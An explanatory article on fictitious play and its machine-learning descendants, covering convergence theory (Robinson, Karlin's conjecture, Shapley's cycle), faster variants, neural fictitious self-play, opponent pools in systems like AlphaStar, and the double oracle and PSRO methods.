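Iterated best response cycles because each new policy is a best response only to the one before it. In fictitious play, each player instead best-responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. George W. Brown described the method in a RAND Corporation report in 1949 and a book chapter in 1951. The name comes from Brown's idea of a player who works through imaginary rounds before playing the game.

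Each player starts with any move. After *t* rounds, let *x*ₜ be the first player's average, meaning the share of rounds in which that player chose each move, and let *y*ₜ be the second player's. The first player then picks a move *a* that is a best response to *y*ₜ, and the average becomes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*t* · *x*ₜ + *a*) / (*t* + 1)

where *a* stands for the policy of always playing that move. The second player does the same against *x*ₜ. A new move counts for only 1/(*t* + 1) of the average, so later moves change it less and less.

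In machine learning, one round may be a whole training run. The developer keeps a snapshot of every policy, trains the next policy against opponents drawn from all the snapshots with equal probability, and then adds the new policy to them. To play the average, the developer draws one snapshot at random before each game and uses it for the whole game.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose both players start with rock and keep their current move whenever it ties for best. They then always make the same move as each other, so one record describes both. A move's score is the total it would have earned against all past moves. Rock's score, for example, is the number of scissors so far minus the number of papers. The players choose the move with the highest score.

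After the first round, paper has a score of 1 and scissors −1, so both players switch to paper. Paper's score then stays at 1, because paper draws with itself, while scissors gains a point every round. Scissors equals paper's score after two rounds of paper and passes it after three, so the players switch to scissors.

| Run | Rounds in the run | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Highest score | Exploitability of the average |
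|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 6 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Rock | 9 | 10 / 3 / 6 | 4 | 0.21 |
| Paper | 12 | 10 / 15 / 6 | 5 | 0.16 |

After these 31 rounds, the best response to the average is scissors. It would have beaten 15 papers and lost to 10 rocks, so the average's exploitability is 5/31, or about 0.16.

From here on, every run is three rounds longer than the last and adds 1 to the highest score. After *n* runs, the players have played 1 + 3*n*(*n* − 1)/2 rounds and the highest score is *n*, so the exploitability is roughly 0.82/√*t*. After 100 runs, or 14,851 rounds, it is down to 0.007. It sometimes rises along the way. One round before the end of the fifth run, it was 4/30, or 0.13, and it rose to 0.16 in the next round, when scissors moved ahead.

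The average therefore settles at equal thirds, but the players cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever, holding each move for longer and longer (297 rounds in the 100th run).

The last iterate, the policy that training ends with, can be much easier to exploit than the average, the mixture of all the policies that training passed through. A developer who stopped after 14,851 rounds and kept only the latest policy would have one that loses every game to the right opponent, while the average would be almost impossible to exploit. A later section covers other methods that make the last iterate itself converge.

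The average of past play can do worse than the last iterate. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023) analyses a game whose moves form a list, where each move beats the one before it and loses to the one after. The last move is the equilibrium. Fictitious play advances along the list and, some time after first reaching the last move, plays only that move. From then on the last iterate is an equilibrium policy, but the average still includes the weaker moves from earlier rounds and approaches equilibrium only at a rate of 1/*t*.

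### Robinson's theorem

Brown conjectured that the averages always lead to a solution of the game. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved this for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. The exploitability of the two averages goes to zero whatever moves the players start with and however they break ties. The theorem covers both simultaneous updates, as in the example above, and Brown's original version, in which the players take turns updating. Taking turns appeared to be faster in Robinson's numerical examples.

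The proof tracks what we can call the total gap. This is the most the first player could have earned in total by playing one move throughout against the second player's record, minus the least the second player could have conceded in total by playing one move throughout against the first player's record. The total gap divided by *t* is the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability. The duality gap goes to zero if the total gap grows more slowly than *t*.

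Robinson assumes that the theorem holds for all smaller games and cuts the play into stretches of equal length. In some stretches, every move of both players is a best response at least once. No score can change by more than the largest payoff *a* in one round, so the scores are fairly close together at the end of such a stretch. The total gap is then at most 4*a* times the length of the stretch, no matter how many rounds came before.

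In any other stretch, at least one move is never a best response. Deleting that move would change nothing, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game, in which the total gap grows slowly by assumption. Over all the stretches together, the total gap is at most a constant plus a slowly growing amount.

### How fast the averages converge

Robinson did not state a rate, but *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) points out that the proof implies one. If the players have *m* and *n* moves, the gap shrinks at least as fast as *t* to the power −1/(*m* + *n* − 2). This is a very weak guarantee. With ten moves each, halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability falls as 1/√*t*, so halving it takes only four times as many.

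In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√*t* in every zero-sum game. This is the usual rate for learning rules with vanishing regret. A player using such a rule eventually earns almost as much per round as the best single move would have earned in hindsight. If both players use such rules, their average play approaches equilibrium.

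Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2021) explain in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that fictitious play looks similar but doesn't have this property. It always picks the move that has done best so far, so an opponent who knows the tie-breaking rule can predict it. In rock-paper-scissors, such an opponent would win every round, even though the fictitious player could have at least broken even by sticking to some fixed move. Any proof of Karlin's rate therefore has to show that two fictitious players don't exploit each other in this way.

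Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture in its strong form, which lets players break ties in any way. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to *n*, and the first player wins a point if the numbers match. They showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as *t*^(−1/*n*).

Their construction for three numbers includes slow play for two. The first player repeats one number while the second catches up on the other two. Both then play the two-number game on those two, and the total gap from that game is added to the gap in the larger one. They stop when the first player has named all three numbers equally often, and the process can start again. The construction works only if the players break a long series of ties in a specific way. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated the same games with random tie-breaking, they saw the faster rate.

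Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that a fixed order for breaking ties is enough to restore the 1/√*t* rate in this game. The result covers every game in which only matching moves have a nonzero payoff, even if each match has a different positive payoff. The arithmetic is like that of rock-paper-scissors. Play goes through phases, and each pair of phases adds at most a constant to the total gap but lasts at least as many rounds as the size of that gap. The total gap therefore grows no faster than √*t*.

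### Games in which fictitious play is slow

Ties alone do not explain the slow convergence, a question these results had left open. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows this with a game of ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap still shrinks only as *t*^(−1/3).

This can happen in a symmetric game in which both players always make the same move. A move draws with itself, so the highest score doesn't change while they repeat a move and can rise only when they switch. Fictitious play is fairly fast in rock-paper-scissors because the players repeat each move for longer and longer, and so switch less often. For it to be slow in another game, something in that game has to keep the players switching.

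Wang's game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, plus a tenth move that the players make only in the first round to set up the scores. While the players spend a long stretch in one copy, small payoffs between the copies raise the scores of the next copy and lower those of the third. When the players move to the next copy, its scores are arranged as they would be much earlier in the cycle, when runs were about half as long, so the players go back to switching often.

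The effect is noticeable at ordinary scales. By Wang's formulas, the average still has an exploitability of about 0.002 after a million rounds, compared with 0.0008 in plain rock-paper-scissors, and halving the 0.002 takes eight times as many rounds. In both games, no payoff after the first round is larger than 1.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily small. For every whole number *k* of 2 or more, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). After a prescribed first move, every round has only one best response. Halving the gap takes 2^*k* times as many rounds, so no single rate of this form holds for all zero-sum games. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini models and checked the proof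 in the proof-checking language Lean.

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly turns a game into a larger and slower one. The first enlargement adds seven moves, and play then goes through a series of stages. In stage *q*:

1. The players go round the rock-paper-scissors cycle *q* times, starting from the point where an undisturbed cycle would be on its *q*th lap. Their runs get longer as usual.
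2. One of the new moves acts as a countdown. Its score stays below the leader's until the *q* laps are over, then edges ahead for a single round.
3. The other six new moves take over. The first three lower the scores of all the old moves, and the last three raise them again.
4. The old moves end up with higher scores than before, but the differences between them are those of lap *q* + 1 rather than lap 2*q*. Only the differences determine what the players do next, so they resume the cycle from lap *q* + 1, with shorter runs.

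Stage *q* raises the highest score by an amount proportional to *q* and takes a number of rounds proportional to *q*². After *q* stages, the highest score is therefore of order *q*² and the number of rounds, *t*, is of order *q*³. The score divided by the number of rounds is then of order 1/*q*, or *t*^(−1/3). Enlarging this whole game in the same way gives *t*^(−1/4), and so on.

This is difficult because the payoffs must stay the same throughout. The payoffs that let the new moves reset the old ones also determine how the new moves' scores drift while the old ones are being played. Abernethy and colleagues write the scores and run lengths as polynomials in *q* and choose payoffs that satisfy both requirements at every stage.

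These particular games are too extreme to matter in practice. In the 11-move game, the smallest non-zero payoff is about 10⁻²³ and the largest is about 3 million. With all payoffs scaled to between −1 and 1, the gap eventually follows 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ · *t*^(−1/3), which is negligible from the start. In the 20-move game, the first stage alone lasts about 10⁶⁷ rounds. But slow convergence doesn't seem to require such extreme payoffs. Wang's game has moderate payoffs, and Abernethy and colleagues also found a seven-move game with the *t*^(−1/3) rate.

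Proofs of the 1/√*t* rate exist for only a few kinds of game. Besides games with two moves per player and the matching games above, Abernethy and colleagues list generalised rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start the same way and break ties by the same rule. The conjecture is still open for games with random payoffs, although experiments usually show 1/√*t*.

### Shapley's example

Robinson's theorem does not extend to games that are not zero-sum. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963) gives the classic counterexample, in which each player has three moves. As van Strien and Sparrow describe it in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games* (2011), one player wants to copy the other, who wants to stay one move ahead. In the simplest version, the first player earns 1 if the moves match, the second earns 1 if they are one move ahead, and in the three remaining combinations both get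 nothing. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time.

If both players start with move 1, play goes through six combinations in a fixed order:

(1, 1) → (1, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 1) → (1, 1)

At each arrow, one player switches to a better reply, and the other then has a reason to switch too.

The current moves also cycle in rock-paper-scissors, but there each run is longer than the last by a fixed number of rounds, so the latest run makes up a shrinking share of the history. In Shapley's game, each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of the history and keeps pulling the average away from equilibrium. At one point in the cycle, one player's average is about 59%, 28% and 13% across the three moves, and the other's is about 41%, 41% and 19%. The averages keep returning to this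 pattern with the moves relabelled.

Shapley proved that the same thing happens in a class of games with similarly ordered payoffs, regardless of how the players break ties or whether they move simultaneously. Cycling doesn't necessarily hurt the players. Here, they earn a combined 1 point per round, compared with two thirds at equilibrium, because the cycle consists of the six combinations in which someone earns a point. But their average play doesn't approach an equilibrium, however long training lasts.

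The failure can also occur when players' interests aren't purely opposed. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples of players who would benefit from coordinating but never do. The problem goes away if the players eventually forget old moves and occasionally act at random. There is also some evidence that people avoid the problem. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of people repeatedly played games with three moves, including a game in which theory predicts that learning is unstable. Their play cycled strongly, but on average it was close to equilibrium.

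### Faster variants

Even at a rate of 1/√*t*, convergence takes a lot of compute if each round is a full training run. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the average still has an exploitability of 0.08 after 100 rounds. Most of the delay comes from overshooting, in which the players keep repeating a move long after the average contains too much of it.

Anticipatory fictitious play, which Cloud and colleagues propose, reduces this. Each player works out what move the opponent would make under ordinary fictitious play, provisionally adds it to the opponent's average, and plays a best response to the result. Each player therefore computes two best responses per round and discards the first.

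With the same starting move and tie-breaking rule as before, no move in rock-paper-scissors is now played more than three times in a row, and the highest score never exceeds 1. After 31 rounds, the counts are 10 rocks, 11 papers and 10 scissors, and the exploitability is 1/31, or about 0.03. Ordinary fictitious play uses about the same number of best responses in 62 rounds, and its exploitability is then still 0.10.

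Cloud and colleagues prove that the method converges in every two-player zero-sum game, with a worst-case bound no worse than the one from Robinson's proof. They prove the much faster rate of 1/*t* only for cyclic games with three or four moves and for games like the list of moves described earlier. No method that averages its past moves with equal weights can generally do better than 1/*t*, because such an average can't change faster than that.

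They also compared the two methods on 1,000 random games with 30 moves per player, allowing each method the same number of best responses. Ordinary fictitious play was often ahead at first, but by about 130 best responses the anticipatory version was ahead in nearly every game.

The results with neural networks were less clear. Cloud and colleagues trained populations of 11 policies on two video games, ten times with each method. Ordinary fictitious play trained each policy against all the earlier ones equally, while the anticipatory version used only the most recent policy and every second earlier one. They estimated exploitability by measuring how much each new policy won from the earlier ones.

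In a simple fighting game, where a player can win at most 20 points, the final estimate was 7.4 with the anticipatory method and 10.6 with the ordinary one. In a game based on collecting rocks, papers and scissors, the two estimates were essentially the same. This measure depends on the new policies being good exploiters, since a policy that has learned little will win little, so the researchers also played the populations against each other and found them about equally strong. Eleven policies may be too few to show much, because the anticipatory method was not reliably ahead in the random games until much later.

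Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, change the weight of each new move instead. Ordinary fictitious play gives it a weight of 1/(*t* + 1). Their method, almost greedy fictitious play, chooses the weight η that makes the duality gap as small as possible:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) · *x*ₜ + η · *a*

The second player's average uses the same η. The method is only "almost" greedy because η must be at least some tiny number δ.

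Rock-paper-scissors shows why the minimum is necessary. If both players start with rock, the best first step gives paper a weight of two thirds. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper, adding any more of it makes the gap larger, so a fully greedy method would choose a weight of zero and stop. The minimum forces the method to add a little more paper, which makes scissors the only best response.

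When the researchers ran the fully greedy version on a computer, rounding errors broke the first few ties. The first four weights were about 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which brings exploitability down to 1/12. Ordinary fictitious play takes 84 rounds to get that low.

Markakis and Santorinaios give a convergence rate of 1/(κ*T*) after *T* steps, where κ is a number that depends on the game. The guarantee is weak if κ is very small, and they could not bound κ. The method also stops improving at a distance from equilibrium that depends on δ. With δ set to 0.0001, the gap in rock-paper-scissors levelled off just under 0.01.

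In experiments on random games with 50 and 500 moves per player, the gap was roughly proportional to the number of moves divided by *T*. Each step takes longer because the computer has to search for the best weight, but the method was still much faster overall. With 50 moves per player, it reached a gap of 0.0001 in just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play.

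All of these games were small enough to write out as payoff tables, so the gap is easy to calculate for any weight. With neural policies, a developer could only estimate it. Markakis and Santorinaios describe their result as convergence of the last iterate, but here the last iterate is a weighted mixture of all the moves so far. A developer who used the method to train policies would still need to keep the old snapshots or train a single policy to imitate the mixture.

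## Learned averages and pools of past opponents

In each round of fictitious play, a player computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy and updates that average. Both steps are simple arithmetic in a payoff table. But in a table for poker, each move would be a complete plan for every situation a player could face, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) showed how learning algorithms can approximate both steps without listing the plans.

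### Averaging policies over many turns

Replacing a collection of old policies with a single policy is harder than drawing one of them before each game, because the single policy has to make each move as often as the collection would. Averaging the old policies' probabilities in each situation gives the wrong frequencies, since some policies reach a situation more often than others.

Suppose two old poker policies count equally. The first opens with a bet 90% of the time and always folds if the opponent then raises. The second opens with a bet 10% of the time and always calls the raise. In nine out of ten games where the player has bet and faces a raise, the first policy is playing, so the average policy should fold there 90% of the time rather than 50%. In general, the average σ of two policies π₁ and π₂ with weights λ₁ and λ₂ is

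σ(*s*, *a*) ∝ λ₁ · *x*₁(*s*) · π₁(*s*, *a*) + λ₂ · *x*₂(*s*) · π₂(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is everything the player has seen so far, *a* is a move, and *x*₁(*s*) is the probability that the first policy makes all the moves needed to reach *s*.

Heinrich and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that ignores how often each policy reaches a situation. They ran exact fictitious play for 400,000 rounds in Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game. The correct rule got much closer to equilibrium in all five runs, while the simpler one gave noisy results.

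The correct average is also easy to learn from examples. A developer can record games played by the old policies and train a new policy to imitate the moves. Each situation appears in the recorded games as often as it should.

### Fictitious self-play

Heinrich and colleagues call their method fictitious self-play. Each round has three steps:

1. The agents play games against one another. Each agent stores what happened in one memory and its own moves in another.
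2. Each agent uses reinforcement learning on the first memory to approximate a best response to its opponents' average policies.
3. Each agent uses the second memory to update a model of its own average policy. In the original experiments, this model simply counted how often the agent had chosen each move in each situation.

The method relies on a 2006 proof by David Leslie and Edmund Collins that fictitious play can tolerate some errors. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages still converge when the best responses are only approximate, provided that the errors in both the responses and the averaging shrink toward zero over time.

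The agents don't have to learn each best response from scratch. Adding a new policy with weight α to the average changes the opponent's behaviour only by that proportion. A response that fell short of the best by ε against the old average therefore falls short by at most ε + α(*R* − ε) against the new one, where *R* is the range of possible payoffs. In round 100 of ordinary fictitious play, α is about 0.01, so the shortfall grows by at most 1% of the payoff range. This suggests that a limited amount of training per round might be enough, but Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount guarantees convergence.

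In their experiments, learning from samples was worthwhile only in larger games. With 300 seconds of computation, the exact method clearly did better in six-card Leduc hold'em, but it learned more slowly than the sampling method in a 60-card version. They also tested a game equivalent to the last betting round of Texas hold'em, in which each player was likely to hold only certain hands. The exact method spent equal effort on every possible deal, however unlikely, and its duality gap was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. The sampling method reached a gap of 0.11 in 30 seconds.

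### The neural version

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent in neural fictitious self-play has two networks, each with its own memory. The memory sizes below are for Leduc hold'em.

| | Best-response network | Average network |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns** | How much each move is worth against the current opponents | To imitate the agent's own past best responses |
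| **Training method** | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
| **Memory** | The latest 200,000 steps of play | A sample of 2 million moves from the whole of training |
| **Source of new data** | Every game | Only games in which the agent uses its best-response network |

Before each game, the agent chooses the best-response network with probability η, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, and the average network otherwise. The agents must sometimes use their best-response networks to produce new best responses to imitate, but if they always did, their opponents would no longer be training against the average.

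Write π for an agent's average policy and β for its best response. Its opponents then face the mixture

(1 − η)π + ηβ = π + η(β − π)

The average is about to move in the direction β − π, so the opponents are training against a short-range forecast of it. Anticipatory fictitious play uses the same idea.

The average network's memory can't hold everything, but it has to represent the whole of training equally, so it uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory of size *K* is full, the *n*th item seen enters with probability *K*/*n* and replaces a stored item at random. Every item seen so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves, training diverged. Raising η to 0.5 stalled progress.

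In Leduc hold'em, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, which exact fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. Larger networks did better. Heinrich and Silver also trained agents that always played their latest best response, while a second network learned their average policy but never affected play. Neither the latest policy nor the learned average approached equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to training data from a narrow and fast-changing set of situations. The agents therefore have to train against the average as well as record it.

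The method also worked in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Against the three best programs from a 2014 competition, the trained agent lost 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folds loses 750, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in online high-stakes games.

In these matches, however, the agent always chose the move to which the average network gave the highest probability, rather than sampling moves from the learned average. During training, this version lost about 20 per hand to one of the three programs, while the average policy lost about 50. Removing the randomness helped against that opponent, but it made the agent more predictable and so possibly easier to exploit.

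### Drawing opponents from a pool

Developers can use less compute by training a single learner against an opponent pool, a stored set of its own snapshots, without an average network. They then have to decide how often the learner faces each snapshot.

As Hernandez and colleagues point out, the obvious choice of drawing all snapshots with equal probability favours early ones, because they have been in the pool for longer. If the developer adds a snapshot before every game, then over 500 games the learner plays the first one about 6.8 times on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500), but the 250th only about 0.7 times. The earliest snapshots are often little better than random players.

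Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct this by giving each snapshot a weight of roughly 1/*d*², where *d* is 1 for the latest snapshot, 2 for the one before, and so on. Over a long run, the learner meets every snapshot about equally often, but mostly just after the snapshot enters the pool. At any moment, the latest three snapshots account for about 83% of its games. In their ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, this rule brought back the cycling that sampling equally from the whole history had avoided.

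A learner that sampled opponents equally from only the later half of the history tended to beat the snapshots in that half but lost to those just outside it. This result also comes from a single run.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows why discarding old snapshots is risky. Suppose a developer runs fictitious play as in the earlier example, but keeps only the latest 30 policies. After 30 rounds, the exploitability of the pool's average is 0.13. Once the oldest policies start to drop out, play soon settles into a repeating cycle of 21 rounds of one move, 21 of the next, and 21 of the third. The exploitability of the average then swings between 0.33 and 0.70 forever. With the full history, it would fall to about 0.03 after 1,000 rounds.

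Heinrich and Silver found a similar effect in exact fictitious play when they gave each new policy a constant weight, so that old policies gradually faded out of the average. Exploitability levelled off instead of continuing to fall, and it stayed higher with larger weights. At a weight of 1, the method becomes iterated best response. They suggest that training against a small pool of recent policies could have the same problem.

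Some developers train a system against both its current self and past versions. According to Hernandez and colleagues, OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. The training process selected past versions using a regularly updated estimate of how much the system could still learn from each.

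### A best response to the pool is not its average

Robinson's theorem is about the average of all past policies. A developer who trains a network against a pool usually deploys the network itself, which the theorem does not cover because the network is at most a best response to that average.

Descriptions of fictitious self-play can obscure the difference between a mixture of policies and a single trained policy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as computing a best response to a uniform mixture of all previous policies, and adds that "the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium" in two-player zero-sum games. The paper's system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II. Individual networks earned these rankings, rather than the mixture.

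In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the average after 31 rounds has an exploitability of 0.16. A network trained fully against that pool would always play scissors, and its exploitability would be 1.

More rounds make the pool harder to exploit but do not fix the network. Every policy earns 0 against a perfectly balanced pool, so the reward would not push the learner toward the equilibrium. Against a slightly unbalanced pool, a completely predictable policy would earn the most, as it did against the 40/30/30 snapshot.

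In practice, the network may be less extreme, because it usually learns in small steps and often gets a bonus for varied choices, both of which can keep some randomness in its play. But then the snapshots are partly trained policies from a single learner rather than best responses, so even the pool's average may not meet the theorem's conditions.

To deploy the average instead, a developer needs the snapshots or a second network that imitates them. Deploying the average matters less in games like chess, where both players see everything and an equilibrium policy doesn't need randomness. Even there, a network that beats its training pool may lose to an opponent unlike any in the pool.

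### Prioritised sampling

Sampling equally from the pool also wastes games on snapshots that the learner already beats every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which samples opponents according to the learner's results against them. If *p* is the learner's win rate against a snapshot, the probability of drawing that snapshot is proportional to one of two weights:

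- (1 − *p*)^*k* favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest. A larger *k* makes the preference stronger.
- *p*(1 − *p*) favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time.

The table shows how each rule would divide the learner's games among a pool of four snapshots.

| Win rate against the snapshot | Equal sampling | (1 − *p*) | (1 − *p*)² | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
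| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% | 4% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 23% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 56% | 74% | 18% |

AlphaStar used the first weight by default and the second for agents that were struggling, because an agent learns little from opponents it almost never beats.

The first weight makes it harder for the learner to ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose a learner wins 95% of its games against 99 snapshots but 10% against one other. With equal sampling, the difficult snapshot appears in 1% of games, so losing to it hardly affects the average reward. With (1 − *p*)² weighting, it appears in 77% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result.

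Sampling harder opponents more often can partly solve the problem of deploying a best response. Suppose a pool has three snapshots, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and a draw counts as half a win. If the developer weights each snapshot by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the learner's win rate against it, and keeps the win rates up to date, each move earns exactly one third minus the learner's current probability of playing it. A learner that plays too much paper is therefore rewarded for playing less of it, and with small enough steps it ends up playing each move a third of the time. Equal sampling from the same pool would give it no such incentive.

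However, this works only if the pool already contains policies that exploit the learner's mistakes, and it also depends on the choice of weight. Under *p*(1 − *p*), a learner that always plays paper would face only the paper snapshot, because rock, which it always beats, and scissors, which it always loses to, both get zero weight. It would then learn to play scissors, and the cycle could start again.

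Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of their training that used one map and one type of match. They rated the agents against a separate set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
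|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the current self produced a much stronger agent than either pool did alone, but that agent could lose to earlier versions of itself. Mixing the two approaches largely removed this weakness without lowering the rating. The full system used a similar mixture within a league of several kinds of agents.

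### Smaller comparisons in card games

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, the main learning algorithm did only slightly better when trained against its current self than against stored checkpoints. Each win rate came from 1,000 games, so chance alone could explain the gap against any one test opponent. A second algorithm, which learned to estimate the value of each move, showed clearer differences of 3.7 to 6.1 points. For that algorithm, checkpoints were worse training opponents than even a single scripted player.

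The choice of opponent mattered less than how much randomness the learner kept. A small bonus for varied choices raised the main algorithm's win rate against the hardest scripted player from 37.1% to 43.5%, about twice the gain from training against its current self instead of stored checkpoints. These results come from one training run per setting in a four-player game, to which the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

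In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar measured how often agents actually faced each kind of opponent. The learner used *p*(1 − *p*) for 70% of its choices and equal sampling for the rest. It added a snapshot to the pool every 10,000 games and never removed any. The weight was supposed to produce even matches, but in five of the ten training runs the learners were winning 66% to 82% of their games by the end. A sampling rule can't find an evenly matched opponent if the pool doesn't contain one. (The learner also always moved first, which is an advantage in this game.)

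The recipe that required at least 40% of opponents to be fixed outsiders ended up with nearly 60%, because the ordinary rule chose outsiders in some of the remaining games. The share fell to about 30% in two recipes without the requirement, and to 3% in a recipe whose only outsider was a random player.

The fairest comparison is between the two recipes that differ only in the minimum. The extra practice against outsiders roughly halved the language models' win rate against the trained agents, from 14.8% to 7.3%, and worsened the average playoff rank from 14.0 to 17.7. Since that is a drop of less than four places, most of the recipe's poor ranking seems to have other causes.

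An agent can also do well on both measures. The playoff champion, trained with a recipe without the minimum, won all 19 of its matches and beat the language models in 92.2% of games. The best agents trained with the minimum beat them in 92.8%. Each recipe had only one random seed, so these differences may not hold up in repeated runs.

### Frozen partners in cooperative games

A pool can also prepare an agent to work with people. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, first trains several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. It saves each one at several stages of training, so the pool contains partners with different habits and skill levels. A new agent then learns to cooperate with these frozen partners.

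Its developers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, without training on any data from human players. With human partners, the agent scored higher than both agents trained by ordinary self-play and agents trained with a model that imitated people. The human players also preferred working with it. The early snapshots were useful because they gave the new agent practice with slow or error-prone partners, which fully trained copies rarely are.

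Deploying a best response to the pool is less of a problem in a cooperative game. A human partner usually isn't trying to exploit the agent's weaknesses, so the agent has less need to be unpredictable. It matters more that the pool includes partners who behave enough like the people the agent will meet.

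## Populations, leagues and population-based training

Sampling equally from a pool gives redundant snapshots as much weight as useful ones, and prioritised sampling is based only on how one learner does against each snapshot. Another approach is to play all the stored policies against one another and use the results to calculate how much weight to give each.

### The double oracle method

H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003. An oracle here is any routine that finds a best response, and each player has one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as a loop. Each player starts with a few stored policies and repeats four steps:

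1. Fill in a table with the payoff for every pairing of stored policies.
2. Treat the table as a small game and find its Nash equilibrium.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching all the policies in the full game.
4. Add these best responses to the stored policies.

The table traces this on rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock alone.

| Stored moves | Solution of the small game | Exploitability in the full game | Best response |
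|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | 0 | No move gains anything |

So far, the double oracle method has produced the same best responses as iterated best response, which would now go back to rock. Double oracle keeps the old moves, and solving the table balances them exactly. Fictitious play also keeps the old moves, but its average still had an exploitability of 0.16 after 31 rounds.

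The method stops when neither player's best response improves on the stored mixture. No other policy can do better either, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. Until then, each round adds at least one new policy, because the mixture is already an equilibrium among the stored policies and none of them can improve on it. The method therefore reaches an equilibrium in any two-player game with a finite number of policies.

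The drawback is that the method may first have to add every policy in the game, as it does here. Stopping early can also leave a policy that is more exploitable than the one it started with. Suppose the first stored policy is the 40/30/30 snapshot, which has an exploitability of 0.1. Paper beats it, so the solution of the next table is always paper, with an exploitability of 1. After scissors is added, the solution gives the snapshot a weight of five sixths, and paper and scissors a twelfth each. This adds up to a third of each move, so the method finds the equilibrium without storing a policy that always plays rock.

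### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, nobody can list all the policies or calculate exact best responses. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps the same loop but trains each new policy by reinforcement learning. Before each training game, the program draws a frozen opponent from the current mixture. It then simulates games between the stored policies to estimate the table's entries.

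The developer can choose any rule for turning the table into weights, and some choices reproduce earlier methods.

| Weights on the stored policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the latest | Iterated best response |
| Equal | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

The guarantee weakens when the best responses are only approximate. If a training run fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or the run may have missed a policy that would have won.

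The table also grows quickly. With *K* policies for each of *n* players, it has *K*^*n* entries, so with ten policies per player it has 100 entries for two players and 10,000 for four. Each entry takes many games to estimate, and each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues built a less resource-intensive version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel against slightly outdated copies of one another and never stores the full table.

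Another drawback of equilibrium weights is that they are often zero for some stored policies, so a new policy is not rewarded for handling situations that only those policies create. Lanctot and colleagues deal with this by giving every stored policy a minimum probability.

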